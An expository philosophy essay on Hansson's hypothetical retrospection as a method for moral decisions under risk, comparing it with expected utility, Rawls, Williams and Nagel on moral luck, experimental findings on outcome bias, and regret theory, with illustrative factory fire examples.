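# Hypothetical retrospection as a method for decisions under risk

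## What hypothetical retrospection is and the problem it answers

Hypothetical retrospection is a procedure for making moral decisions when the outcome is uncertain. Before choosing, the decision-maker imagines the different ways events could turn out and asks, from the standpoint of each future, whether the choice would be morally defensible given what they knew when they made it. The Swedish philosopher Sven Ove Hansson proposed it in *Hypothetical Retrospection* (2007) as an alternative to averaging good and bad outcomes, the dominant method in professional risk analysis.

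The 2007 article concentrates on decisions that affect other people, though Hansson thinks much of it carries over to choices that affect only the chooser. He later wrote a book, *The Ethics of Risk* (2013), in which the chapter *Reflecting on the Future* deals with risks that raise no conflict between people, such as those that someone runs alone or that a group shares equally. Separate chapters deal with the conflicts.

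An *option* is a course of action the chooser could take (Hansson's word is "alternative"). A *branch* is one of the ways events could develop after the chooser takes an option, and a *viewpoint* is a point in time in a branch from which someone judges the earlier choice. A choice is *defensible* from a viewpoint if, judged from there, it was morally permissible. It need not be the best choice available, and more than one option may be defensible.

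### Risk, uncertainty and expected utility

Decision theorists call a decision one "under risk" if the chooser can assign probabilities to the possible outcomes, and one "under uncertainty" if the chooser cannot, or can do so only in part. Hansson observes in his Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry *Risk* (2007) that, strictly speaking, only idealised devices such as fair dice and coins present decisions under risk, and that anyone who treats a real decision this way is simplifying it. An engineer with long records of how often a component fails can reasonably treat the failure rate as known, but an expert's estimate for a new type of component is much less reliable, even if it is an equally exact number.

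The standard rule for decisions under risk is to maximise expected utility. Utility is a number for how good or bad an outcome is. To find the expected utility of an option, one multiplies the utility of each possible outcome by its probability and adds up the products. With three outcomes this gives

p(x₁)·u(x₁) + p(x₂)·u(x₂) + p(x₃)·u(x₃),

where p is the probability of an outcome and u its utility. The rule is to choose an option with the highest total or, when all the outcomes are losses, the lowest expected loss.

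In Hansson's example, if every death is equally bad and deaths add up, a 1 in 1,000 chance that 1,000 people will die has an expected loss of one death, so it counts the same as one certain death. Risk analysts almost universally value deaths this way, though Hansson acknowledges that expected utility theory does not require it.

Counting like this does not allow extra caution about disasters. The encyclopedia entry compares a 1 in 1,000 chance that one person dies with a 1 in 100,000 chance that fifty people die. The expected number of deaths is 0.001 in the first case and 0.0005 in the second, so under a rule of minimising expected deaths, it is a mistake to choose the first risk in order to be surer of avoiding a catastrophe. The rule also ignores whether people agreed to a risk and whether those who bear it are the ones who benefit.

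Hansson thinks moral philosophers have mostly not filled the gap, because they have discussed cases in which the agent knows what each act will bring about and have left the uncertain cases to decision theory. His entry contrasts dropping a brick from a high building onto a person with dropping one without first checking whether anyone is below. The second act is a different kind of wrong, and it seems wrong even if the brick hits nobody. The fault lies in taking the risk, and a description of the outcome leaves that out, whether or not the brick hits someone.

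### The instability complaint

Hansson's more practical complaint is that people who accept an expected utility argument before an accident rarely stand by it afterwards. Suppose a company calculates that a safety measure costs more than it is worth on average, leaves it out, and then has the accident that the measure would have prevented. If the calculation was right beforehand, it is still right, because it already accounted for the possibility of such an accident. But Hansson observes that companies seldom make this defence. They admit that they should have done more, or they claim that someone else was responsible. He adds that accident investigators ask what happened, why, and how to avoid a similar event, not whether the accident was defensible as part of a beneficial average. He concludes that, in this practical sense, maximising expected utility is not a stable strategy.

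Automatic train protection on British railways is a real case. This computer-controlled system stops trains from passing red signals or going too fast. *The Economics of Automatic Train Protection in Britain* (1996) reviews a decision not to install it generally on the main lines, because its costs far outweighed its benefits, although it would certainly have saved lives. Fatal collisions followed at Southall in 1997 and Ladbroke Grove in 1999. In March 2001 a joint inquiry under Lord Cullen and Professor Uff called for regulations to require full automatic protection by 2008 on all routes where trains exceed 160 km/h, as Railway Gazette reported in *Law may impose ETCS in Britain*. The economics had not obviously improved. In *Risk, Fear, Blame, Shame and the Regulation of Public Safety*, the philosopher Jonathan Wolff put the cost of the system then under discussion at close to £100 million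 for each passenger life saved, when British regulators valued preventing a death at a little over £1 million.

The point about investigators counts for little against expected utility. Hansson's evidence is the Swedish accident board, and Swedish law fixes that board's questions. Under section 6 of the *Accident Investigation Act* (1990), an investigation must clarify the course of events and the causes, and provide a basis for preventing a recurrence and for assessing the emergency services. A board with that remit would not mention expected utility, whether or not the original decision was sound.

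Companies have legal reasons to keep quiet about their risk analyses. In *Corporate Risk Analysis*, Viscusi gave almost 500 people eligible for jury service a scenario about a car accident, and varied whether the company had done a risk analysis and of what kind. Even a sound analysis did not make punitive damages less likely, and a company that used a higher value of life in its analysis faced a larger penalty. Any lawyer who knew of this result would advise a company not to mention its analysis. But the experiment also supports Hansson, because ordinary citizens judging a decision after an accident did not count a good calculation in the company's favour, even though, as Viscusi notes, balancing risk against cost is central to the standard legal test for negligence.

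The defender's better reply is that people judge badly after accidents, and that we should correct their judgment and keep the rule. The response to the Hatfield derailment, which killed four people, is a good example. The industry imposed speed restrictions across the network, and services became so unreliable that passengers switched to cars. Wolff cites an estimate of as many as five extra road deaths in the first month. He also reports indications that the hundreds of millions recently spent on rail safety could have saved perhaps ten times as many people on the roads. Evans (2013), in *The economics of railway safety*, describes strong institutional, legal and political pressures towards rail safety measures whose benefits fall well below their costs. On this view, the original decision about train protection was right and the inquiry's demand was a mistake. Wolff does not think the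 argument settles the matter, because if safety policy has any aim besides reducing the objective risk, such as making people less afraid, the calculation must include that aim.

Hansson concedes part of the defender's case. In *Philosophical Perspectives on Risk* (2004) he imagines a region that expects 300 road deaths a year if seat belts are compulsory and 400 if they are optional. With so many accidents, chance evens out, so a government that makes seat belts compulsory can be fairly sure of fewer deaths. Regulators can extend the argument by applying the same rule to a large group of decisions, such as all those about safety equipment in cars, so that bad luck in one place offsets good luck in another. The argument fails for unique or very rare events taken singly, and no grouping of decisions could offset a nuclear war.

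So the complaint is strongest where a severe event is also rare. It is also stronger as a point about justification than as an observation of what people say, because companies' silence after accidents is weak evidence that they had no good defence. Whether a company has a good defence to offer the people harmed is a separate question, which it can ask before an accident as well as after.

### The three principles

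Hansson starts from the ordinary advice not to drink so much tonight because you will regret it. Such advice works because the consequences are foreseeable. When they are not, the chooser must consider several possible futures, and wants a decision that will not turn out to have been morally wrong in any of them. Hansson uses three principles to turn this aim into a method.

In a retrospection, the chooser imagines being at a point in one of the possible future branches and evaluates the decision from there, comparing it with the other options. The chooser applies present values and judges the decision by what he or she was justified in believing when making it. If a fire breaks out in the imagined branch, for example, the chooser may not reason as if he or she had known that it would. The evaluation covers the whole course of events up to that point as well as the state of affairs at the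 end.

Nobody can examine every branch, so the method includes a principle for finding viewpoints. For each option, the chooser should look for the developments in which that option would be hardest to defend. A decision to do without sprinklers would probably be hardest to defend after a fire, while a decision to buy costly ones may be hardest to defend after years without a fire in which the owner lacked the money for something else.

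The remaining principle is about how to choose. The *main rule* is to choose an option that is defensible from every viewpoint that can follow it, if there is one. If there isn't, the *fallback rule* is to choose an option whose worst failure is least serious. Hansson also offers a short version for risk managers: "make a decision that you can defend also if an accident happens." *Uncertain Machine Ethics Planning* (2025), a paper on ethical decisions by machines, describes the idea as imagining the moral reaction to a decision in every eventuality. That is a fair summary as long as the reaction takes account of what the chooser could have known.

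### The factory owner

Hansson's main example is a factory owner who installs an expensive fire alarm in a building that is only in temporary use. If the building closes without the alarm ever going off, the owner can still think the purchase was right, because at the time of the decision there were other possible futures in which the alarm would have saved lives. If there is a fire, the owner may wish the building had sprinklers, which are much more expensive and highly effective. But the owner may still judge the decision correct, because a future without a fire was much more probable, and in that future the price of sprinklers would have ruled out other investments.

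Hansson gives no figures, so the ones below are invented for illustration, and they add the option of installing nothing. Each loss, in arbitrary units, includes the price of the equipment and all the harm a fire does to people and property. The chance of a fire is 1 in 100.

| Option | Loss without a fire | Loss with a fire | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| No protection | 0 | 100 | 1.0 |
| Alarm | 1 | 41 | 1.4 |
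| Sprinklers | 10 | 15 | 10.05 |

The expected loss for the alarm, for example, is 0.99 × 1 + 0.01 × 41 = 1.4. An owner who minimises expected loss therefore installs nothing. The alarm does better on average than installing nothing only if the chance of a fire is above 1 in 60, and sprinklers do better than the alarm only if it is above about 1 in 4.

Suppose the owner installs nothing, a fire breaks out, and workers die. The owner could argue that a fire was improbable and that without one the alarm would have been a waste. This is true, but the waste would have been only 1 unit, and the alarm would have cut the harm from a fire from 100 to 40. Most people would probably find this defence inadequate, and they need not rely on hindsight, because the owner knew beforehand that a cheap precaution would prevent more than half of the harm from a fire and that other people would suffer that harm.

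An owner who bought the alarm is in a better position after a fire. Sprinklers would have limited the loss to 15 instead of 41, and the owner may well regret not having them, but regret alone is not a reason for blame. The alarm prevented 60 units of harm at a cost of 1, while sprinklers would have cost 9 more units than the alarm and prevented a further 35 units of harm. The owner can again appeal to the branch without a fire, and that appeal is now much more persuasive. If there is no fire, the alarm has cost 1 unit, and the owner can point to the branch in which it would have been needed. On these judgments, the alarm satisfies the main rule and doing nothing fails it. Sprinklers may satisfy it too, depending on what the owner would have had to give up to pay for them.

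In each case the owner judges the decision from one branch but appeals to what could have happened in another. This is legitimate because the owner is judging a decision made before they knew which branch would occur, when they had to prepare for all of them. Considering the other branches also means that the method does not always require the most expensive precaution. If only the fire mattered once it had happened, an owner could never justify choosing anything less than sprinklers.

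A defender of expected utility could object that the table is wrong. If doing nothing is indefensible after a fatal fire, then 100 was too low a figure for the deaths, and with any figure above 140 the alarm has the lower expected loss as well. This is a good reply, and if the owner accepts it, the two methods recommend the same thing. But the owner found that the figure was too low by imagining the fire. Some of what seems wrong in the case also concerns how the owner treated the workers, such as exposing them to danger to save a small sum, and a higher figure for the deaths may not capture that.

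### A framework for moral argument

The verdict on the factory relied on a moral judgment that saving 1 unit does not justify leaving workers without an alarm. That judgment does not follow from the three principles. Hansson calls his proposal a framework for argument, meant to sharpen moral intuitions about risk and uncertainty, and says explicitly that it is not a complete moral theory.

Hansson explains the role of hypothetical retrospection by comparison with John Rawls's theory of justice, which has two parts. One is a setting for reasoning, the "original position", in which people choose the rules of their society without knowing what place they will have in it. The other is a set of criteria, chiefly two principles of justice, for evaluating what people do. Hypothetical retrospection corresponds to the setting, and expected utility maximisation to the criteria. However, Rawls uses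 the original position to derive general rules, which people then apply to actual problems, whereas Hansson's decision-maker applies hypothetical retrospection directly to the problem at hand. Also, nobody will ever be in the original position, but a decision-maker may really have to defend a past choice, as a factory owner might after a fire.

People with different moral views can therefore consider the same branches and reach different conclusions. Someone who thinks that workers have a right not to face avoidable dangers will condemn the owner who installed nothing. Someone committed to maximising expected utility can imagine the burnt-out building and the dead, and still hold that doing nothing was right at odds of 1 in 100. Using the procedure does not show that this position is wrong, but anyone who holds it has to be willing to defend it to the families of the dead.

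## Asking whether the chooser could rightly be blamed

In a note to his article, Hansson lists several philosophers, going back to Plato, who tested choices by imagined hindsight before he did. The closest to his own view is Rawls, who argued in *A Theory of Justice* (revised edition 1999, first published 1971) that a rational person always acts so that he need never blame himself, however things turn out. This rule is part of Rawls's account of what makes a person's life go well and is separate from the original position.

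### Rawls's rule against self-reproach

Rawls thinks that what is good for a person depends on the plan of life that would be rational for that person. Such a plan is a loose arrangement of aims, fairly detailed for the next few years and vague about old age. A rational plan must fit the principles of rational choice, applied to everything relevant in the person's situation. Among the plans that fit, it must be the one the person would choose with *deliberative rationality*, which means with full awareness of the relevant facts and after careful thought about the consequences.

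Under the principles of rational choice, people should use the most effective means to a given aim. They should also prefer one plan to another if it achieves all the same aims and more, or if it makes some aims more likely and none less likely. In Rawls's example, a traveller who can do everything in Paris that they wanted to do in Rome, and more, should go to Paris. But Rome usually has something that Paris lacks, and then these principles do not determine which city to choose.

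That is why Rawls needs deliberative rationality, an idea he takes from the Victorian philosopher Henry Sidgwick. Sidgwick defined a person's good as what they would want now if they accurately foresaw and adequately imagined the consequences of every course open to them. Rawls applies this to plans by having the planner imagine what it would be like to carry out each plan and choose the one that best serves his or her more fundamental desires.

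Nobody has this much knowledge, so Rawls distinguishes two ways in which a plan can be rational. A person's plan is objectively rational if they would choose it with full information, and subjectively rational if they do the best a rational person can with the information they have. Suppose someone spends years training as a typesetter, and then computers make the trade obsolete. With full information they would have trained for something else, so the plan was not objectively rational. But if they had no way of knowing this would happen, they have nothing to reproach themselves with. Rawls says they may regret the choice, but not because it was open to criticism.

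For Rawls, a plan was wrong if the person reasoned hastily, was confused about what they really wanted, or refused to think and so ran into trouble they admit they should have thought to avoid. A bad outcome does not by itself show that the plan was wrong. Rawls also thinks people should stop deliberating when a better plan would not be worth the time needed to find it.

Rawls's rule that a rational person is "always to act so that he need never blame himself" follows from this. It limits people to risks that are worthwhile, so that if the worst they had reason to foresee happens, they can still maintain that their choice was above criticism. Rawls compares this to a duty towards other people. A person at fifty should have no complaint against the person they were at twenty, even if they have had to endure hardship for the sake of something good. He also applies the idea to the original position,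 where people must not agree to principles that could lead to self-reproach if the worst possibilities came about.

### From prudence to what we owe others

Hansson keeps two parts of Rawls's rule. He judges a choice by what the chooser could have known, and he tests it against the worst foreseeable outcomes. But Rawls's rule is about prudence. His planner mostly gambles with his or her own future, and may reasonably decide that a chance of a career in dance is worth the risk of poverty. The factory owner who does without a fire alarm gambles with other people's lives. It isn't enough that the owner can look back without self-reproach, because the workers may still have a complaint. So Hansson asks whether the choice was morally permissible, where Rawls asks whether it was rational for the person who made it.

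Hansson also replaces the life plan with a search through the branches that could follow a single decision. This protects him from an objection that Charles Larmore makes to Rawls in *The Idea of a Life Plan* (1999). Larmore argues that a good life is not one lived according to a plan, because much of what makes life good is unexpected and people later judge their earlier choices by changed preferences. The point about surprise hardly affects Hansson, since a person can decide about sprinklers without a view of their whole life.

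The British philosopher Bernard Williams found a different difficulty in Rawls. If I am responsible to my future self as I am to other people, I am a kind of trustee for my own future, and trustees must be cautious. They may not gamble with children's money, even if the children would get all the winnings. This is a problem for Rawls, who seems to have thought that his rule left people free to choose how much risk to run. It is much less of a problem for Hansson, whose choosers often are in a trustee's position. Williams is the best-known critic of the idea that success and failure are irrelevant to whether a choice was justified, yet he accepts here that winning does not excuse someone who gambled with what belonged to others.

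### Williams's Gauguin

Williams made his case in "Moral Luck", an essay he published in 1976 and revised in 1981. His main example is a man loosely based on the painter Paul Gauguin, who leaves his family for a life in which he can paint. This Gauguin cares about his family and knows that they will suffer. He does not know whether he will ever be a good painter. Williams claims that "the only thing that will justify his choice will be success itself." The argument goes roughly like this:

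1. When Gauguin leaves, he has no justification that he could give, because nobody can yet tell whether he will succeed.
2. If he becomes a great painter, he will have a justification. If he turns out not to have the talent, he will have none, and will have been wrong to go.
3. Whether he has the talent is, relative to anything he can know when he decides, a matter of luck.
4. So whether his choice was justified depends partly on luck, and he can find out only afterwards.

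The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Luck* concludes that rational justification depends on luck, at least in some cases. This contradicts Rawls, who holds that a Gauguin who thought carefully has no reason to reproach himself if he fails.

Williams argues that no justification is available beforehand because no moral rule he considers would provide one. A rule that great artists may leave their families is no use to a man who does not know whether he is a great artist. A rule that people may leave if they are convinced they are great artists would excuse the deluded. Williams thinks that requiring the conviction to be reasonable is no better, and he asks whether Gauguin should consult professors of art.

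This last step is too quick. Art schools select students on their promise every year, and although they make many mistakes, they have some evidence to go on. Gauguin can also assess other things, such as what his family will live on and whether he has any alternative. The philosopher Susan Wolf has asked why he had to leave France in order to paint. These questions may not produce a rule, but Hansson's method requires only a comparison of the options on the available evidence. And if Gauguin has no justification for leaving at the time he leaves, the natural conclusion is that he should stay, rather than that we must see the paintings before judging his choice.

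Williams has a more interesting reason for thinking that success can justify a decision. Most decisions belong to a series. If I plan a journey badly, I regret it by resolving to plan the next one better. If I planned it well and still missed the train, I have nothing to learn and can stand by my decision. But Gauguin's choice does not belong to such a series. If he succeeds, painting will be much of what gives his life meaning, and he cannot, from within that life, fundamentally regret the decision that led to it. If he fails, he will have given up his family for a project that proved worthless, and he can only regret it. In this sense, Williams says, success can justify the decision *for him*.

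R. Jay Wallace accepts much of this in *The View from Here* (2013), but denies that it amounts to a justification. In a case he takes from Derek Parfit, a girl decides to have a child while very young, although she could have waited and given a later child a better start. Once she loves the child, she cannot wish that she had waited. Yet the decision was bad, and she can say so. Wallace explains that someone who wholeheartedly affirms a thing they love is also committed to affirming whatever had to happen for it to exist, however objectionable. Similarly, a person whose parents met as refugees may be unable to wish that there had been no war, but this does not justify the war. A successful Gauguin can therefore be glad that he went and still have wronged his family.

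This seems to be the decisive reply, though Williams's argument is hard to interpret. In *Gauguin's Lucky Escape*, Gerald Lang calls Williams's essay "famous but misunderstood".

Williams also concedes that even a successful Gauguin gains no right to have his family accept his justification. He compares this to politics, where we may approve of what a politician did while the people he cheated in doing it still have a justified complaint. Near the end of the revised essay he goes further, and allows that perhaps we should accept that success does not bring a *moral* justification. The luck would then lie in how Gauguin's life, and his justification for it, relate to morality. If so, Williams has not refuted the test that Hansson needs, because even a successful Gauguin still lacks a defence of his choice to the people it harmed.

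### Luck as evidence

Not every failure would show that Gauguin was wrong to go. Suppose he is injured on the way to Tahiti and can never paint again. His family has suffered for nothing, so he is not justified, but Williams says the injury does not show that he is unjustified either, because it is external to the project of becoming a painter, unlike a lack of talent, which is internal to it.

An internal failure need not come from the chooser alone. Williams's other example is Tolstoy's Anna Karenina, who leaves her husband and son for Vronsky. Too much depends on their relationship and it collapses, which is an internal failure because the relationship was central to what she was attempting. Vronsky's suicide would also have been an internal failure. If he had died in an accident, her new life would have ended, but not through an internal failure.

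The distinction seems right, but a simpler explanation for it is that outcomes are evidence about the choice. Bad paintings are evidence that Gauguin had little talent, and so may have had little reason to believe he was talented. We learn nothing about his talent from an injury. Williams himself says that the injured Gauguin will never know whether he was wrong, which sounds like a remark about missing evidence.

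Some invented numbers show how strong such evidence can be. Suppose that half the people who give up everything for art have good grounds for believing in their talent, and that 40% of them succeed, while the other half have poor grounds and only 5% succeed. If all we know of someone is that they succeeded, the chance that they had good grounds is

(0.5 × 0.40) / (0.5 × 0.40 + 0.5 × 0.05) = 0.89.

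If all we know is that they failed, it is

(0.5 × 0.60) / (0.5 × 0.60 + 0.5 × 0.95) = 0.39.

We can therefore reasonably think better of those who succeeded if we know nothing else about them. But if we then read the letters and see the early sketches, and can tell what grounds each person had for leaving, we learn nothing more from the outcome. If someone with poor grounds succeeded or someone with good grounds failed, that was luck, and it doesn't change how good the decision was.

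A defender of Williams could answer that having talent is different from having grounds to believe in it, since two people might have equally promising sketches when only one has the makings of a great painter. That is true, but Rawls's distinction between subjective and objective rationality already accounts for it. Leaving was subjectively rational for both people and objectively rational for only one. Blame depends on subjective rationality, since neither of them could have known more.

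Hansson relies on the same idea when he discusses accidents. He notes that an accident gives us a reason to reconsider whether we were justified in thinking it so improbable. This means looking again at the evidence we had beforehand, and we may find that the belief was justified.

### The lorry driver and agent-regret

In Williams's other famous example, a lorry driver runs over a child through no fault of his own. He will feel differently about it from any spectator, even one sitting next to him in the cab. People will rightly try to comfort him by telling him it wasn't his fault, but we would have some doubts about a driver who accepted this too readily.

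Williams calls the driver's feeling *agent-regret*. A person can have it only about their own actions or actions they took part in, and it typically involves a wish to make amends. He suggests distinguishing it from an onlooker's regret by asking whether the driver's unease would end if he learned that insurance had paid the victim's family. If it would, he was regarding the death as an onlooker would, as a loss that somebody had to bear. With a child's death we would expect something more, such as a wish to do something for the parents even though nothing could compensate them.

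It is not obvious what it means to regard one's own action from outside. Wojtowicz, in *Bernard Williams on regarding one's own action purely externally* (2018), considers and rejects three interpretations, one of which is that the person fails to recognise what they have done. But the driver's case is clear enough without a definition.

Williams stipulates that the driver is not at fault, and the driver's feeling is appropriate anyway. The example therefore shows nearly the opposite of what it is sometimes taken to show, which is that we are to blame for things beyond our control. Williams uses it to argue that nobody could treat all the unintended results of their actions as a matter for the insurers and still keep their sense of who they are. Rawls and Hansson can both agree, since neither says that a person who chose well should feel nothing.

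Suppose the factory owner bought the alarm, a fire broke out, and a worker died despite it. The purchase may have been entirely defensible, but the owner would misunderstand the situation if they answered the worker's widow by explaining the relative costs of alarms and sprinklers. The owner owes her an account of what happened, and probably help. Someone using the method should therefore ask, when imagining that branch beforehand, both whether they could defend the choice and what they would owe.

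### Nagel's four kinds of luck

Thomas Nagel replied to Williams at the symposium where Williams first presented the essay, and much of the later debate follows Nagel's version of the problem. He starts from the principle that we should not judge people morally for what is beyond their control, and describes four ways in which luck seems to affect moral judgment regardless:

- luck in one's character and inclinations (now usually called *constitutive* luck)
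- luck in the situations one faces (*circumstantial* luck)
- luck in the earlier causes that determine what one does (*causal* luck)
- luck in how one's actions turn out (*resultant* luck).

In a standard case of resultant luck from the discussion of Nagel's *Moral luck* (1976), two drivers both forgot to have their brakes checked. Both cars' brakes fail, but only one driver finds a child in the road. If we rightly judge that driver more harshly, our judgment depends on something neither driver controlled. Nagel found it hard to give up either the harsher judgment or the principle that people should be judged only for what they control, and he did not claim to have a solution.

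Hansson's method is meant to exclude resultant luck, since the chooser judges the decision on the information available when it was made. It does not exclude other kinds of luck. For example, one employer may face a choice in which every option seriously harms someone, while another never faces such a choice. The first employer may be unable to satisfy the main rule, however careful their retrospection.

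Nagel's problem starts from how we judge other people, while Williams's claim about Gauguin concerns what a person can coherently think about his own life. Experimenters can check whether people do judge Nagel's unlucky driver more harshly.

### Do people judge by outcomes?

Kneer and Machery, in *No luck for moral luck* (2019), found that people who see only one version of a story blame the chooser more when the outcome is bad, but that most people who see both versions blame the chooser equally. In the main story, a mother is about to bath her two-year-old son when the phone rings. She tells him to stand by the tub and leaves the room for five minutes. In one version she comes back to find him drowned, and in the other he is standing where she left him.

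In the first experiment, 196 people each read one version and rated the mother's conduct on seven-point scales. Those who read about the drowning gave harsher ratings for wrongness, blame and especially punishment. In the second, 95 people read both versions and rated both mothers. The large majority rated them the same on everything except punishment, where a substantial minority wanted the unlucky mother to suffer more. The researchers repeated this with 320 people and a story about a toymaker who uses paint without testing it, although the supplier has a history of lead contamination. In one version, three children die.

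| Judgment | Difference between groups who read one version (bath) | Gave both agents the same rating (bath) | Gave both agents the same rating (toymaker) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrongness | 0.44 | 89% | 89% |
| Blame | 0.39 | 87% | 83% |
| Permissibility | 0.26 (not significant) | 96% | 90% |
| Punishment | 0.79 | 64% | 55% |

The differences between groups are in standard deviations, so the effect on punishment was large and the others were small to moderate.

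A further experiment with 566 people helps explain the harsher ratings. People who read about the drowning put the probability of an accident at 59% on average, against 47% for those who read the harmless version. They also agreed more strongly that the mother should have believed an accident was likely. But the two groups did not differ significantly in what they thought she knew or believed. So people seem to have judged the unlucky mother more careless because knowing that the boy had drowned made a drowning seem more probable. Kneer and Machery call this a mistake due to hindsight bias, the tendency to overrate how foreseeable a known outcome was. In the toymaker story, differences in judged probability and negligence accounted for the outcome's effect on judgments of wrongness and blame, but only for part of its effect on punishment.

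Kneer and Skoczeń, in *Outcome effects, moral luck and the hindsight bias* (2022), followed this up with ten experiments on 2,043 people. One of their stories resembles Hansson's factory case. A strawberry farmer houses her workers beside a river that flooded two years ago. This year she believes there will be no flood, and spends the money for flood protection on new kitchens. Either nothing happens and the workers are pleased with the kitchens, or an unexpected storm floods the houses and kills a worker and two children. The 169 people in this experiment each read one ending. Those who read about the deaths thought a flood had been more probable, and they judged the farmer more negligent, more blameworthy and more deserving of punishment. The ending again affected blame mainly by changing how probable people thought the flood had been and how negligent they thought the farmer was. Those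 two judgments explained only about a third of the effect on punishment. Across the experiments, the outcome affected people's judgments much less when they could compare the two endings.

These results favor Hansson's test, which is about permissibility, the judgment that outcomes affected least. More importantly, someone doing a hypothetical retrospection is in roughly the position of the people who read both stories, because they judge the decision from one branch while keeping the others in mind. Accident investigators and newspaper readers see only the branch that happened. A chooser who predicts how the public would react to a disaster should therefore expect a harsher verdict than a fair retrospection would give, and should not substitute that prediction for the retrospection.

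There are reasons not to rely on the exact percentages. People who read two stories that differ only in their endings may guess that they are supposed to answer consistently. In the earlier side-by-side studies that Kneer and Machery review, only about two thirds of people gave matching answers. The participants were American online workers. The mother and the toymaker were also both careless, so the stories don't directly test how people judge someone who took a reasonable risk and was unlucky.

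Kneer and Machery also claim too much when they conclude that there is no puzzle of moral luck. Even if most people think the two mothers are equally to blame, it does not follow that they are. And the bath story does not address Williams's argument, which is about what Gauguin can think of his own life, not how strangers judge him.

The result for punishment needs a separate explanation, because between a third and a half of people wanted different penalties in the two cases even when they saw both stories. Kneer and Machery point out that punishment may serve purposes such as deterrence, so it need not match blame exactly. A manager who asks "could I be punished for this?" is therefore asking a different question from Hansson's, and the answer may well depend on luck.

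### Whether the outcome may change the verdict

Anyone using the method must first decide whether the outcome of a choice can change the judgment on it. If the outcome can't, the owner who installed no alarm did wrong whether or not there was a fire, like the person who drops a brick without looking. This conclusion is demanding, since most people who take such risks get away with them and never think about them again.

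Asking about blame also affects how one should read the main rule. The options and the information are the same in every branch, so in principle a choice should be defensible from all the viewpoints that can follow it or from none. If the owner finds that going without an alarm looks fine in the branch without a fire and terrible in the branch with one, at least one of those judgments is mistaken. Either the owner overlooked the danger to the workers in the first branch, or used hindsight in the second. On this reading, imagining several branches is a way to catch such mistakes. Hansson does not describe the method this way, and his fallback rule, which compares how badly options fail in different branches, suggests that he expects real judgments to vary between branches. They can vary because people notice different things in each branch, but a user should reconsider the judgments before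 accepting the variation.

If success or failure can change the verdict, the main rule becomes much harsher. Gauguin can foresee a branch in which he goes to Tahiti and turns out to have no talent. On Williams's view he would be unjustified there, so going is not defensible from every viewpoint, however promising his sketches are. The same would apply to a surgeon who offers a dying patient a new operation, if its failure were enough to make the offer wrong. The main rule would then forbid any risky but worthwhile project unless the alternatives were just as bad. Williams would certainly not want this, since he thinks we have reason to be glad that people like Gauguin try. Giving less weight to improbable failures would avoid this result, but it would mean averaging over outcomes again, with justification in place of utility.

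Whether a choice was permissible should depend on the options and evidence the chooser had, not on how the choice turned out. Williams's examples give no good reason to think otherwise where other people bear the risk. Outcomes can still change what a person is glad of, what amends they owe, and perhaps what penalty they should face. They can also be evidence that the chooser overlooked something.

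## Keeping blame apart from regret

Hansson begins from the everyday warning that someone will regret a choice, but he does not want people to aim to avoid regret. In one of his examples, an investor declines an offer to put their savings into a high-risk company. Half a year later the company has boomed and its shareholders are rich. The investor may regret staying out and still recognise that declining was right, given what they knew at the time. Hansson concludes that neither predicted regret nor a predicted wish to have acted differently is a good guide to decisions.

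Suppose the savings are 100 units, and the company has a 1 in 50 chance of multiplying them by ten and otherwise goes bankrupt. Investing then loses 80 units on average (0.02 × 900 − 0.98 × 100 = −80). But staying out carries the greater possible regret, because the investor could miss a gain of 900, whereas investing could lose only 100. Someone determined to avoid the larger regret would therefore invest all their savings, despite a 98% chance of losing them.

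Hansson borrows a distinction from Weber's *The Resilience of the Allais Paradox* (1998). *Outcome regret* concerns how things turned out. *Decision-making regret* requires the person to think, looking back, that they had a reason at the time to choose differently. An investor who studied a company's accounts, declined to invest and missed a gain has only outcome regret. An investor who threw the accounts away unread may have both if the accounts showed a large new order. Hypothetical retrospection should bring out only decision-making regret.

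A person can also have reason for decision-making regret even when the outcome gives them nothing to regret. A factory owner who installs no fire alarm and never has a fire could not have had a better result, but still ignored a good reason to protect the workers.

### Minimax regret and regret theory

Decision theorists have turned regret into exact rules. The American statistician Leonard Savage gave the best known, *minimax regret*, in 1951. Write u(a, s) for the utility of option a in state s, where a state is a way the world might be whatever the person chooses, such as there being a fire or not. The regret for an option in a state is the gap between its result and the best result that any option would have given in the same state:

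r(a, s) = (highest u(b, s) among all options b) − u(a, s).

The chooser finds the largest regret each option could bring and takes the option where it is smallest. The psychologist Zeelenberg (1999) points out in *The use of crying over spilled milk* that this rule is useful when people know nothing about the probabilities, but that it ignores them even when they are known.

*Regret theory* uses probabilities. Bell (1982), in *Regret in Decision Making under Uncertainty*, started from evidence that people choosing between uncertain sums of money do not always maximise expected utility. The usual explanation was that they find it too hard to do so consistently. Bell suggested that they may give up some financial return to avoid learning later that another option would have been better. Graham Loomes and Robert Sugden published a similar theory the same year and presented it as an account of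 rational choice.

In their theory, someone prefers option x to option y when

p₁·Q(x₁ − y₁) + p₂·Q(x₂ − y₂) + … > 0.

Here p₁ is the probability of the first state, x₁ and y₁ are the utilities of the two options in that state, and so on for the other states. The function Q converts a difference in utility into regret if x did worse, or into what the theory calls rejoicing if x did better. Equal and opposite differences cancel out, but a difference twice as large counts for more than twice as much. Without that extra weight for large differences, Q(d) would be proportional to d, and the rule would be the same as maximising expected utility.

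### The factory under each rule

In the invented figures for the factory, the chance of a fire is 1 in 100. The smallest possible loss is 0 units without a fire and 15 with one. An option's regret in each case is its loss minus the smallest possible loss.

| Option | Regret without a fire | Regret with a fire | Maximum regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| No protection | 0 | 85 | 85 |
| Alarm | 1 | 26 | 26 |
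| Sprinklers | 10 | 0 | 10 |

An owner who follows minimax regret therefore buys sprinklers, and would still buy them if the chance of a fire were one in a million.

For regret theory, let Q square each difference and keep its sign, so that Q(9) = 81 and Q(−26) = −676. The alarm compares with the other two options as follows:

- against no protection: 0.99 × (−1) + 0.01 × 3,481 = 33.82
- against sprinklers: 0.99 × 81 + 0.01 × (−676) = 73.43.

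Both totals are positive, so the owner buys the alarm. An owner who maximises expected utility still installs nothing. The three rules give three different answers from the same figures.

Hypothetical retrospection plausibly leads to the alarm as well, because if there were a fire, the owner could defend having installed it but could not defend having installed nothing. However, this conclusion rests on a moral judgment about what employers owe to people they expose to danger, whereas in regret theory it results from a calculation that uses squaring.

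One can see the difference by supposing that every figure in the table stays the same but nobody works in the building, so a fire would destroy only the owner's own stock. All three formal rules still give the same answers. In a retrospection, however, the owner no longer has to answer to anyone who was put in danger, and could reasonably decide to take the chance.

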